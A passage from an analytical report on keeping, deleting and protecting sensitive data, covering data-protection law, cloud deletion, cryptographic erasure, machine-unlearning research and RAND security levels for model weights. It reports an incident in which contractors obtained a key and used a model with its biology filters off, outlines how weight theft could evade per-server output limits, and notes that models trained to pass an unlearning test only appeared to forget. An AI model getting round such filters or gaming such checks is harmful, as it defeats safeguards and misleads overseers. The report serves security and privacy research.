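Schneier's examples support measures short of deletion as well as deletion itself. Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, could have deleted its customers' identifying details after processing their card payments, but it would have given up the income from automatic monthly charges. Some of the records that thieves took from OPM were decades old. The agency could have moved its older records offline or onto a more secure network, although this would have made them slower to use.

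Schneier's 2016 argument that companies overestimated the value of old data is weaker now. Schneier cited research showing that extra data added little to tasks such as personalised advertising, but AI developers have since found uses for enormous amounts of old text. Better AI makes an archive both more valuable to its holder and more dangerous if stolen, so AI progress alone isn't enough to decide whether to delete it.

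### The case for keeping

Nobody can repeat 50,000 interviews from 2016, because the participants have aged and their jobs have changed. A model that can read them all in an afternoon might notice an early sign of a workplace illness that no interviewer asked about. The participants gave their time to help researchers learn, and deleting the interviews may waste some of it.

Early deletion can also hurt the people in the records. In 2010 the UK's Home Office destroyed landing cards that showed when thousands of people from the Caribbean had arrived decades earlier. Officials later treated some long-settled residents as illegal immigrants, and many struggled to prove how long they had lived in the country. Former staff said they had used the cards to confirm arrival dates. The Home Office said it destroyed the cards to comply with data-protection law, and disputed that they would have proved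 anyone's right to stay.

An organisation may also delete records because they show its mistakes. A lender that erases the data behind its decisions after a month protects its customers' data from thieves, but makes it much harder for a rejected customer to show discrimination. Short retention periods therefore deserve more suspicion when the records could be evidence against the holder.

Deletion, like theft, can't be undone. A holder who isn't sure of an archive's value can keep it this year and still delete it next year. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, waiting a year to find out more may be sensible. But the same reasoning would seem to justify waiting every year, and over ten years the chance of theft grows to nearly 10%. Setting an end date stops the holder from postponing the decision indefinitely.

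Some people argue that deleting old data achieves little because attackers can get fresher data elsewhere, and for some kinds of data the evidence for this is good. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) describes how journalists got 3.6 billion phone locations from a data broker and used them to find where tens of thousands of national security and military officials lived and worked. Someone who can buy such location data has little reason to steal a shop's ten-year-old customer addresses.

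The argument fails for confidential interviews and private messages because attackers usually can't buy them. Fresh data can make these more dangerous, since a current online profile may supply the name missing from an old transcript. If an archive is stale and replaceable, its holder probably has little use for it either.

Deleting most commercial data early seems better than keeping it, because the company can usually keep totals and discard the individual records. The case for keeping data is much stronger for research, medical and public records that nobody could recreate, provided that an offline copy is secure enough and still usable.

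### What European law requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) already requires part of this procedure. Under its storage-limitation principle, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require. The organisation must also be able to show that it complies, so it should record its reasons and dates.

The GDPR's preamble, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, recommends that organisations set time limits for erasing data or reviewing it periodically, so that they don't keep it longer than necessary. The ICO notes that the UK's similar law sets no specific time limits for different types of data, so each organisation has to justify its own.

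The GDPR gives researchers more freedom by letting organisations store personal data for longer if they use it solely for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, with suitable safeguards. They must still use data that no longer identifies people if that would serve the purpose. The university could rely on this exception to keep its transcripts after the original project ends. A company would find it harder to use the exception to keep chats for improving its products. European regulators have drafted guidance on how the GDPR applies to research, with public comments open until 25 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

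None of these limits applies to anonymous data, so holders have an incentive to describe their archives as anonymous. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), issued in July as a draft for consultation, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. *Schrödinger's data* (2026), a guide to the draft by the law firm Lewis Silkin, warns holders not to rely on having no wish to identify anyone, because if they could easily hire someone to do it, that counts as a means they are reasonably likely to use.

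Under the draft, the university would have difficulty calling its archive anonymous if it had identified 7% of the participants in its own test at $2 per attempt, even if nobody there had ever wanted to know who they were.

The EU's definition of personal data may still change. The European Commission proposed a narrower one, but White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that EU governments want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position, so the existing definition still applies.

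Other laws can require an organisation to keep what it would prefer to delete. Tax, employment and medical rules often set minimum periods, and a court can order a company to preserve evidence, as happened to OpenAI. The GDPR permits processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation. The organisation can move the records it must keep to a separate store with few users, and delete the rest on time.

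### The US bulk-data rule

The Justice Department's rule, in force since 8 April 2025, limits who may access data but not how long anyone may keep it. It bans or restricts commercial deals that could give "countries of concern", such as China, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The thresholds for a large amount include 100 people for genomes, 1,000 devices for precise locations and 10,000 people for health or financial data, counted over 12 months.

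The Department of Justice's rule on foreign access to Americans' data applies "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". Companies had asked the Department to exempt data that met recognised standards for removing identities. It refused because countries of concern are trying to identify people in such data, and because weakly protected data carries similar risks to the original. It also declined to define "de-identified" because the techniques keep changing. The Department cited AI as one development that makes foreign access to the data more dangerous.

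Others asked for an exemption for strong encryption, and one argued that quantum computers were too far from decrypting data in bulk. The Department replied that encryption "is not a panacea", because it fails if the wrong people can get the key. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 also support its caution.

One critic objected that applying the rule to encrypted data would make privacy technology less useful. The Department answered that the rule bans some deals and permits others with conditions. An American company may not sell bulk health records to a Chinese data broker, however well it has removed the names. It may use a Chinese-owned supplier if it follows CISA's security requirements, which can include effective anonymisation or post-quantum encryption. The rule therefore still gives companies a reason to protect data well in supplier, employment and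 investment agreements, but not in banned sales.

The Department set its thresholds low because small disclosures add up. If 50 companies each gave the same foreign buyer the genomes of 99 people, the buyer would have nearly 5,000. The rule exempts federally funded research and some clinical trials, so many university archives will fall outside it. A university without an exemption would have to check the rule before letting a Chinese state-owned company store health interviews with 10,000 Americans.

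The compliance duties were fully in force by August 2026, according to White & Case (2026). Companies that make restricted deals need a written compliance programme and a yearly independent audit. They must also keep complete records of each deal for at least ten years, so a rule meant to protect data also creates a new archive. Those records should contain as little of the underlying personal data as the law allows.

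The Department of Justice said it would watch how technology develops and could change the thresholds through new rules. Holders can find the current text on its *Data Security* page, which lists a correction from April 2025 and answers to common questions, updated in September 2025. A change to the thresholds should also trigger an early review.

### Suggested treatment by kind of asset

No law or standard sets the periods in this table. They are inferences from the evidence on each kind of asset, and they apply to material the holder still controls. A legal duty to keep or delete something overrides them.

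| Asset | What to keep | For how long | Review early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview audio | Nothing, unless the voices are part of the research | Until someone has checked the transcripts | Voice matching or cloning improves |
| Pseudonymised interviews and posts | An offline copy, without the most identifiable items if research allows | While a named purpose lasts, with tests every six months | A test passes the limit set in advance |
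| Phone location trails | Totals by area and time | Weeks for the individual trails | A new attack works on broader areas or shorter trails |
| Fingerprints, face data and genomes | Only what has no substitute | While a named purpose lasts; assume lifelong sensitivity | The holder or a supplier has a breach, or the owner changes |
| Ordinary chat logs | Categories and totals | About 30 days for the text, unless the user wants a history | The company expects a lawsuit |
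| Flagged chats and agents' action logs | The actions, with only the text that investigators need | Two to three years | Better detection tools appear |
| Retired model weights | One encrypted offline copy | While research or accountability needs it | Someone extracts personal data from a similar model |
| Unpublished AI methods | One restricted set of records | Until the method is public or obsolete | A rival publishes it, or someone with access leaves |
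| Private source code | Current versions, and old ones that customers still use | Until customers stop using the product | A stronger model can search for flaws |
| Data on the most dangerous pathogens | One copy in a secure research environment | While approved research needs it | A new biological model can learn more from it |

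## Deleting data so that it stays deleted

An organisation that deletes something on its end date has to find every copy and make each one unreadable, and pressing delete often does neither. The computer usually removes only the entry that records where the file is, then marks the space as free. The contents stay on the disk, where recovery software may find them, until new data overwrites them. Many databases work similarly, because rewriting a large table to remove one row is slow.

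### Where one customer's record goes

Suppose an online pharmacy keeps its database on Google's servers, and a customer asks it to delete her account, including her prescription for an antidepressant. Google Cloud (2024) aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of a request, and may then keep it recoverable for up to 30 days in case the request was a mistake. Clearing the data from live systems, including replicas in other data centres, generally takes about two months from the request. Backups can hold it for up to 180 days, because each one is a snapshot of a whole system and Google waits for it to expire.

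If the pharmacy also stored a scan of the prescription as a file in Cloud Storage, it could by default restore the scan for seven days after deleting it. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* says this protects customers against accidental and malicious deletion.

Google's timeline does not cover copies that the pharmacy keeps or sends elsewhere. In the table, the first two times come from Google and the rest are assumptions for the example.

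| Copy of the record | What removes it | Time after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Live database and replicas | Google's systems overwrite it | About 2 months |
| Google's backups | The snapshots expire | Up to 180 days |
| Cache (a temporary copy that helps pages load faster) | The cache expires | 1 day |
| The pharmacy's own backup tapes | The pharmacy reuses the tapes | Up to 1 year |
| The delivery company's system | The company acts on the pharmacy's request | 90 days |
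| A spreadsheet on a manager's laptop | Somebody remembers it | No limit |

The spreadsheet is probably the greatest risk. The manager may have exported a year of customer records to check one bill, and the pharmacy's deletion software has no record of the file. Preventing such exports, for example by letting staff search the database without downloading it, is easier than finding them later.

A deleted record can also come back. If the database fails in the fourth month and the pharmacy restores an older backup, the customer's account returns with it. The pharmacy therefore needs a list of deleted account numbers so it can repeat the deletions after every restore. The list should contain only the numbers, and the pharmacy should keep it until no backup contains those accounts.

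### Clearing, purging and destroying

The usual reference for erasing storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), also known as SP 800-88. The current version, Revision 2, replaced the 2014 version on 26 September 2025. In a public draft from that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) describe three methods:

- **Clear:** overwrite every location that the user can reach, or reset the device if it doesn't allow overwriting. This stops someone with ordinary tools.
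- **Purge:** make recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, while leaving the device potentially reusable.
- **Destroy:** make recovery equally infeasible and leave the device unable to store data, for example by melting or burning it.

Clearing is unreliable on flash memory, which phones and most laptops use. Flash drives have spare cells and move data around to spread the wear. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of storage, only 900 of which the user can reach. Overwriting all 900 could leave old data in the other 124. Repeated overwriting, which people used to do as many as 39 times on magnetic disks, doesn't help. A drive's built-in purge command can reach the spare cells, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly.

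Physical destruction also gets harder as disks get denser, because each fragment holds more data. The draft advises against relying on shredding for anything but the least sensitive material.

A cloud customer can't shred the provider's disks and usually doesn't know which ones hold its data, so cryptographic erasure may be the only way to purge that data.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

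Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key, typically in a fraction of a second. It can make a backup unreadable months before the backup expires. It also works on stolen encrypted copies, provided the thief never got the key, so it is the only kind of deletion that can affect copies outside the holder's own systems.

However, the encrypted data, or ciphertext, survives. Chandramouli and Hibbard explain that the effort needed to read it depends on the weaker of the key and the cipher. Anyone with a copy can wait for a better attack, like an eavesdropper who records traffic to decrypt later.

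One widely used cipher has already become breakable. The US government adopted DES in 1977 with 56-bit keys, of which there are 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. If a company had tried to erase its DES-encrypted tapes in 1990 by destroying the key, anyone with the tapes and such a machine could have read them eight years later.

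A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine trying a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one. A quantum computer could in principle find it in a number of steps that is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, or 2^64 for a 128-bit key and 2^128 for a 256-bit key. Quantum steps are slow and the search is hard to divide between machines, so 128 bits may be enough for a long time. But a 256-bit key takes little extra computing and is a sensible choice for genomes or medical records.

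These figures apply to symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. Storage systems normally use it for the data, then encrypt the data key with a second key, which is called "wrapping". If the wrapping is also symmetric, an attacker faces an equally hopeless search once the second key is destroyed.

Public-key wrapping is much riskier. If the system wrapped the data key using RSA or elliptic curves, the wrapped key and the public key may both survive. An attacker who learns to break that system can work out the private key from the public one, unwrap the data key and read the data, however strong the symmetric cipher was. A large quantum computer could do this, and the weaknesses announced in December 2026 might allow it sooner. The holder should destroy the data key and every wrapped copy of it, as well as the private key. If a stolen backup already contains a wrapped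 copy, the data's safety depends on the public-key system remaining unbroken.

Keys also have backups. If there are ten copies of a key and the holder has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, there is a nearly 10% chance that at least one survives (1 − 0.99^10). Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on key destruction for devices whose keys have been backed up, unless the organisation is confident about where those keys went. They also rule it out where sensitive data was on the device before encryption was turned on.

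### Summaries and embeddings

The pharmacy may also have made new material from the customer's record. Suppose its support software summarized her calls, including her questions about side effects. A search for her account number will miss the summary if it doesn't include that number.

The software may also have turned her messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and are used to find similar texts. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues showed that a model could reconstruct 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings. They also recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes. An organisation should therefore delete a text's embeddings along with the text, which is easy if it stored the account number with each embedding and very hard if it didn't.

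If the pharmacy trained a model on its records, the model may have memorised some of what this customer wrote. No particular part of the weights corresponds to her, so there is no simple way to delete that text.

### Retraining a model without the record

The surest way to remove a record from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining a large model for each request costs far too much, so a developer can instead leave the record out of its next model and delete the old one after retiring it. A developer that has promised to preserve its old weights, as Anthropic has, can't delete the old model.

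In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which needs less computation than full retraining. The developer might split the data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers by vote. To delete one record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, which takes about 5% of the computation needed to retrain them all. The developer also saves each model at intervals during training, so retraining can start from the last version saved before the record was used. If each model goes through its data once, this roughly halves the remaining computation on average.

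Much of the saving disappears when many people ask at once. With S parts and k records scattered at random, the expected share of the parts that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

SISA splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so deleting a record means retraining only the model that learned from it. With 20 equal parts and records spread at random, the expected share of models to retrain is 5% for one deleted record, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which would badly weaken a language model. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that SISA does not scale to training large language models.

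### Approximate unlearning

Developers of large models have therefore turned to approximate machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. One common method trains the model to reduce

L_retain − L_forget

where L_retain measures how badly the model predicts text it should keep, and L_forget how badly it predicts the text it should forget. Training makes the model worse at the deleted passages while trying to preserve everything else. But a model can satisfy this formula by learning not to say something that it still knows.

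Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves as if it lacks some knowledge has lost it. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models further on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Its weights had therefore kept something from the earlier Korean training, although tests of its answers would not have revealed this.

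Song and colleagues looked for such traces in 398 public models on which eight unlearning methods had been used to remove facts about invented authors. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author and checked whether the name was among the leading candidates in the model's inner layers, even though the model didn't say it. In 85% of the models, the name appeared there more often than in a model that had never seen the facts, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant.

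Some unlearning methods worked much better than others. Only 26% of models treated with one called NPO had significantly more traces than the model that had never seen the facts. Training models to answer "I don't know" did worst, typically leaving the names as accessible inside the model as before any unlearning.

Private details that a model has been made to forget can sometimes be recovered without further training. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people with birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers. They trained a model to memorise these details, then tried five ways of making it forget some of them. After one of these, the model typically answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers still recovered up to 97% of those postcodes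 by examining its internal scores. This required access to the model's internals, which a thief with the weights would have but an ordinary chatbot user would not.

### Whether forgotten knowledge returns

Further training often brings deleted knowledge back quickly. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that forgotten information from news articles re-emerged after 75 training steps on a small part of the deleted text. *BLADE* (2026) presents a newer method that, in one test, kept deleted facts out of a model's answers far better than seven others. But this method also became less effective after one round of training on the deleted material.

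Retraining a model on all the deleted facts is a weak test of privacy, because an attacker who already has those facts doesn't need the model. A stronger test is to train the model on other data and then ask it for the deleted facts.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that had been trained on facts about 200 invented authors and had then unlearned ten of them. Further training on questions about other authors' full names made the model produce the unlearned names again. With one unlearning method, the recovery was complete. Training on different facts about the ten unlearned authors had much less effect, so similar wording mattered more than a shared subject. The pharmacy could therefore accidentally bring back a deleted customer's details by training its model on similar forms from new customers.

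Some unlearning methods resist recovery better. Yoon and colleagues suppressed this kind of recovery by rewording the deleted questions in many ways before unlearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that slowed relearning more than several older methods did, though less than full retraining.

Lee and colleagues went further by training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs, so that it copied the behaviour but not the weights. A version that needs less computing partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights, then repairs them by training on the original unlearned model's outputs. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% of the computing. That could be worthwhile for removing a dangerous ability, but it is far too much computing for one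 customer's request. Their language models had only about 100 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

Most of these experiments used invented people whose details the researchers had taught the model. A real record that appeared once among trillions of words may leave a much weaker trace, or none. Even so, a developer shouldn't tell someone that unlearning has erased their data when the evidence shows only that the model has stopped repeating it.

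### Leaving data out from the start

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the alternative of filtering data before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, and for some of them removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the data. They used a list of keywords to find suspicious documents, then a small model to check those. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

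The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas attackers can usually undo other defences within several hundred steps. Further training on harmless general text did not weaken the effect of filtering, though it quickly undid another defence that had been applied after the original training.

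Filtering cannot stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the researchers trained the model further and also gave it passages containing the answers, every defence they tested failed. This limitation matters less for personal data, because anyone who can put a record in the prompt already has it.

The bigger problem is that the pharmacy can't know before training which customers will later ask for deletion. It can still leave out whole categories, such as prescriptions or the messages of anyone who hasn't agreed to their use. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better for entire fields of science than for niche topics, so a filter may also miss scattered mentions of one person. Still, leaving out records that the model doesn't need takes less work and is more reliable than removing them afterwards.

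### Orders to delete models

Regulators can avoid the problems of unlearning by ordering a company to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had kept photos it promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face embeddings of users who had not consented to them, and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

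The FTC reached a similar settlement in 2022 with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data its Kurbo app had unlawfully collected from children. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face-recognition images and the algorithms built on them, and to tell other companies that had copies to delete those too.

A regulator that orders a company to delete a model trained on unlawful data does not have to prove what the model has memorised, and the order stops the company from profiting from that data. Such orders suit specialised systems better than a general language model that millions of people use and that contains a small amount of unlawful data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that national authorities could order the erasure of a model trained on unlawfully processed data, but that their measures must be proportionate.

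An order to delete data can also come too late. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company had filed for bankruptcy the year before, and several parties had already held its data.

### Checking that the data has gone

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish between verifying that an erasure process finished and validating that it removed the data. A demagnetising machine can work perfectly and still leave all the data on a solid-state drive, because flash memory isn't magnetic. They recommend recording each device's serial number, the method and tool used, and who checked the result.

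The best check on the pharmacy's backups is a restore test. Staff restore an old backup on an isolated machine, apply the list of deletions and search for accounts that should be gone. They should then erase the machine, or the test will leave behind another copy of the data.

The pharmacy can also plant records of invented customers, ask for the records to be deleted in the usual way, and then search for them. Each should have a unique name and an email address that appears nowhere else. If an advertisement later arrives at one of those addresses, somebody has kept a copy. If the pharmacy plants 30 records and finds no trace of them, deletion could still be failing for up to about 10% of records, at 95% confidence. With 300, the limit falls to about 1%. Planted records are good at exposing a supplier that ignores every request, but they probably won't reveal a manager who exported one real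 customer's file.

A similar test works for models. A developer can put invented sentences in the training data, try to make the model forget them, and check whether it still assigns them a higher probability than similar sentences that were not in the data. The developer should repeat the check after further training, but should not train the model to pass it. When Song and colleagues trained models to score well on their own test for hidden traces, the scores improved but more of the forgotten knowledge came back later.

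Suppliers can provide a signed statement that they have deleted the data, which is useful if it lists the systems, the backups and the dates. The statement may still be false if the supplier is mistaken or dishonest. Facebook obtained written assurances that Cambridge Analytica and others had destroyed its users' data, but in 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed. A right to inspect the supplier's systems gives more protection than a signed statement alone.

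Logs of key destruction are stronger evidence if a secure device creates them automatically. The holder should check when the key was destroyed, not just when deletion was requested. Amazon's key-management service, for instance, normally waits at least seven days after a request so that customers can cancel. Even a log showing that the service destroyed its own copy can't rule out that someone exported the key earlier or saved the data without encryption.

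A data holder can't prove that no outside copy exists, because it can search only the places it knows about and can access. After a thorough deletion, the pharmacy can tell its customer that it has removed every copy it could find and which suppliers have confirmed doing the same, but it can't promise that nobody else has her prescription.

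## Protecting what is kept and responding to past theft

The pharmacy can't delete everything. The law may require it to keep some prescriptions for years, and a hospital needs its patients' histories for as long as it treats them. These records need protection that will still work when thieves have much better tools.

### Which attacker to plan for

A holder should protect its material against the strongest attacker it expects for as long as the material stays sensitive, even if nobody that strong is interested today. A clinic's genetic test results may attract only petty criminals now, but the results will stay sensitive for decades, and petty criminals are becoming more capable. In a threat report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The report covers people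 who misused Anthropic's own models, so it is better evidence of what a lone attacker can do than of how many such attackers there are.

How early the holder has to act depends on whether it can improve the protection later. If somebody copies an encrypted file in 2026, the clinic can't change the encryption on that copy, so it has to withstand every attacker until the file stops being sensitive. The clinic can replace the lock on its server room later, so there it only has to stay ahead of attackers from year to year. But if a more secure building would take five years to plan and build, the clinic has to start now on a design for the attackers of 2031.

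### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for model weights after interviewing more than 30 experts. Each level is a set of measures that should stop a certain class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the scale to algorithmic insights, using the same five classes of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation |
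|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
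| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These budgets will buy more as attacks get cheaper. If the cost of an operation halved every year, one that costs $10 million today would cost $1 million in about 3.3 years (log₂ 10), and a criminal gang could afford it. Some of a state's advantages, such as its power to tap phone networks or give its spies legal cover, wouldn't get cheaper. Still, a developer that needs only level 3 today may need much of level 4 by 2030.

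At level 3, a developer keeps its weights on a few central systems, lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and runs a programme to detect insider threats. It also has two independent layers of security, compared with four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25% at level 3, 6% at level 4 and 0.4% at level 5. Real layers are rarely fully independent, because one administrator may control several of them.

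At level 4 the developer stops trusting ordinary software and hardware at critical points. It uses confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the machine's administrators while the data is in use, and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and a server running the model sends out 10,000 tokens a second, or about 40 kilobytes. If the hardware caps output at that rate, copying the weights through this server would take 19 months and leave no room for customers' replies. But a service with 100 such servers sends out 4 megabytes a second, and a thief who took a different part of the weights from each could finish in six days. This suggests that such limits work best for copies of the model that few people use. RAND's experts argued heatedly about them. Some considered the limits extremely useful and easy to live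 with, while others thought they would not stop theft and would severely harm legitimate use.

At level 5, any weights not in public use stay on a network with no outside connection, and even approved staff can't carry large amounts of data out of the room. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could achieve level 5, and that developing and installing the missing measures might take about five years. Ordinary weights stay sensitive for only about a year, so a developer has to start this work long before it trains the model it wants to protect.

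### What the higher levels cost in daily work

Protecting insights disrupts daily work more than protecting weights, because an employee can memorize a method and leave with it. At level 3, researchers can't use their own devices or removable drives, and software restricts copying and screenshots. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to start noticing the constraints at this level.

At level 4, the company bans wireless internet where people do sensitive work and allows remote work only from approved, fixed locations. Employees must report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and let the company review what they publish. They must also take holidays, partly because a stand-in may notice something the usual person has been hiding. At level 5, nobody works remotely on protected insights or has access to more than one of the most sensitive projects. The company may also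 need living quarters on site.

AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several projects, so these rules could slow the work they are meant to protect. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered the strictest physical measures essential to defend against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money. Neither side had measured results to settle this, because the levels rest largely on expert judgement.

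A company can choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if the weights are more likely to be targeted. It seems excessive to ask researchers to live on site to protect a method that a rival may publish within a year, unless the method would make a dangerous ability cheap to develop.

### How secure OpenAI and Anthropic are

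The Financial Times reported on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic lack sufficient protection against state-backed attackers (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

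Assessors working from outside can miss safeguards, but Anthropic's own account supports their main conclusion. According to Faisal, the company's August risk report described its security as not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic treated sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown flaws, as out of scope for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer meets the necessary standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company recommends industry-wide protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's level 4.

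An incident in April 2026 shows that level 3 threats are also a problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key, then used Anthropic's models for work outside their assignments. They could do this for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it found out through an outside tip.

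Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do much more about security and should be required to. The evidence supports at least her claim that they could do much more. If a developer at level 3 trains a model that a state would badly want, it should plan for the possibility that the state will get a copy.

### Offline storage and split data

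Offline storage is one of the measures that weaken much more slowly as attackers improve, because an attacker on the internet can't reach a disk in a safe, however good their AI is. But an attack can still arrive through hardware that someone plugs in. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection, probably after travelling on a USB drive. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. An offline archive therefore needs its own computer, cables and drives, which staff never use for anything else.

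Splitting material between several places means a thief has to succeed more than once. The usual way to split personal data is to store names separately from the records, but this becomes less effective as AI improves, because AI can often work out the names from the records alone.

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, doesn't have this weakness. Suppose the secret is a number s. The holder picks a random number r and gives three separate stores the shares

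s + r, s + 2r and s + 3r

The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. If s is 7, r is 4 and the numbers wrap at 11, the shares are 0, 4 and 8. Anyone with two shares can work out r and then s. Anyone with only the first share, 0, learns nothing about s, because every secret from 0 to 10 fits that share with some value of r. No future computer will change that, just as no computer can break a correctly used one-time pad.

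If each store has a 1% chance of theft a year, a single store has a 9.6% chance over ten years, but the chance that thieves rob at least two of the three is 2.6%. The holder can lower that chance by picking a new r every year and destroying the old shares. Shares from different years don't fit together, so a thief would have to rob two stores in the same year, and the ten-year chance falls to about 0.3%. These figures hold only if the thefts are independent, which they wouldn't be if one administrator had the passwords to all three stores.

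Each share is as large as the original, which hardly matters for 50,000 interview transcripts. For larger archives, the holder can encrypt the data and split only the key, though the data's secrecy then also depends on the cipher. Splitting suits material that people rarely open, because anyone who wants to read it must first combine the shares, and a thief can steal the combined copy.

### Compartments

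Compartments limit how much one person can leak. Suppose 200 employees can see all of a company's methods, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance that everything leaks is then 18% a year. If the company divides its methods into ten compartments with 20 people in each, the chance of some leak is still 18%, but each compartment has only a 2% chance of leaking.

In RAND's scheme for protecting insights, compartments begin at level 2, where the company informally limits each insight to the teams that need to know it. At level 3 the company keeps formal access lists. At level 4 it separates the compartments with encryption and allows only AI coding assistants that run on its own systems, though each assistant still needs limits on which compartments it can search.

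### Trusted research environments

Compartments don't help when many outsiders have a good reason to use the data. In a trusted research environment, researchers send their code to the data instead of receiving a copy. Examples include OpenSAFELY, which covers health records in England, and the SAIL Databank in Wales. Bloomfield and colleagues want such environments for the most dangerous pathogen data.

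A researcher using OpenSAFELY writes a program and tests it on artificial records. The system then runs the program on real records and adds the job to a public log. Staff check the results before releasing them and remove, for example, counts so small that they might identify a patient.

This arrangement keeps working as AI improves because the holder can change the rules for everyone at once. If a new model learns to identify patients from their prescriptions, the holder can hide the prescriptions the same day. A university that has emailed its transcripts to 40 researchers would have to ask each of them to delete their copy and trust them to do it.

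Released results can't be recalled, and they can reveal more together than separately. Suppose one table shows that 12 people in a town have a rare disease, and a later table, which leaves out everyone over 90, shows 11. Anyone who compares them learns that one person over 90 has the disease. The checkers therefore have to keep track of earlier results, or add noise using differential privacy.

AI training raises a similar problem, because a model trained inside a trusted research environment may memorise records, and exporting its weights would then export those records too. Bloomfield and colleagues would ban the export of raw weights for models trained on the most hazardous data. They acknowledge that existing environments have been shown to work for ordinary research but not for large training runs, which may need special computing clusters. A trusted research environment also puts many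 valuable records in one place, so it needs better security than any single user would need.

### Forward secrecy

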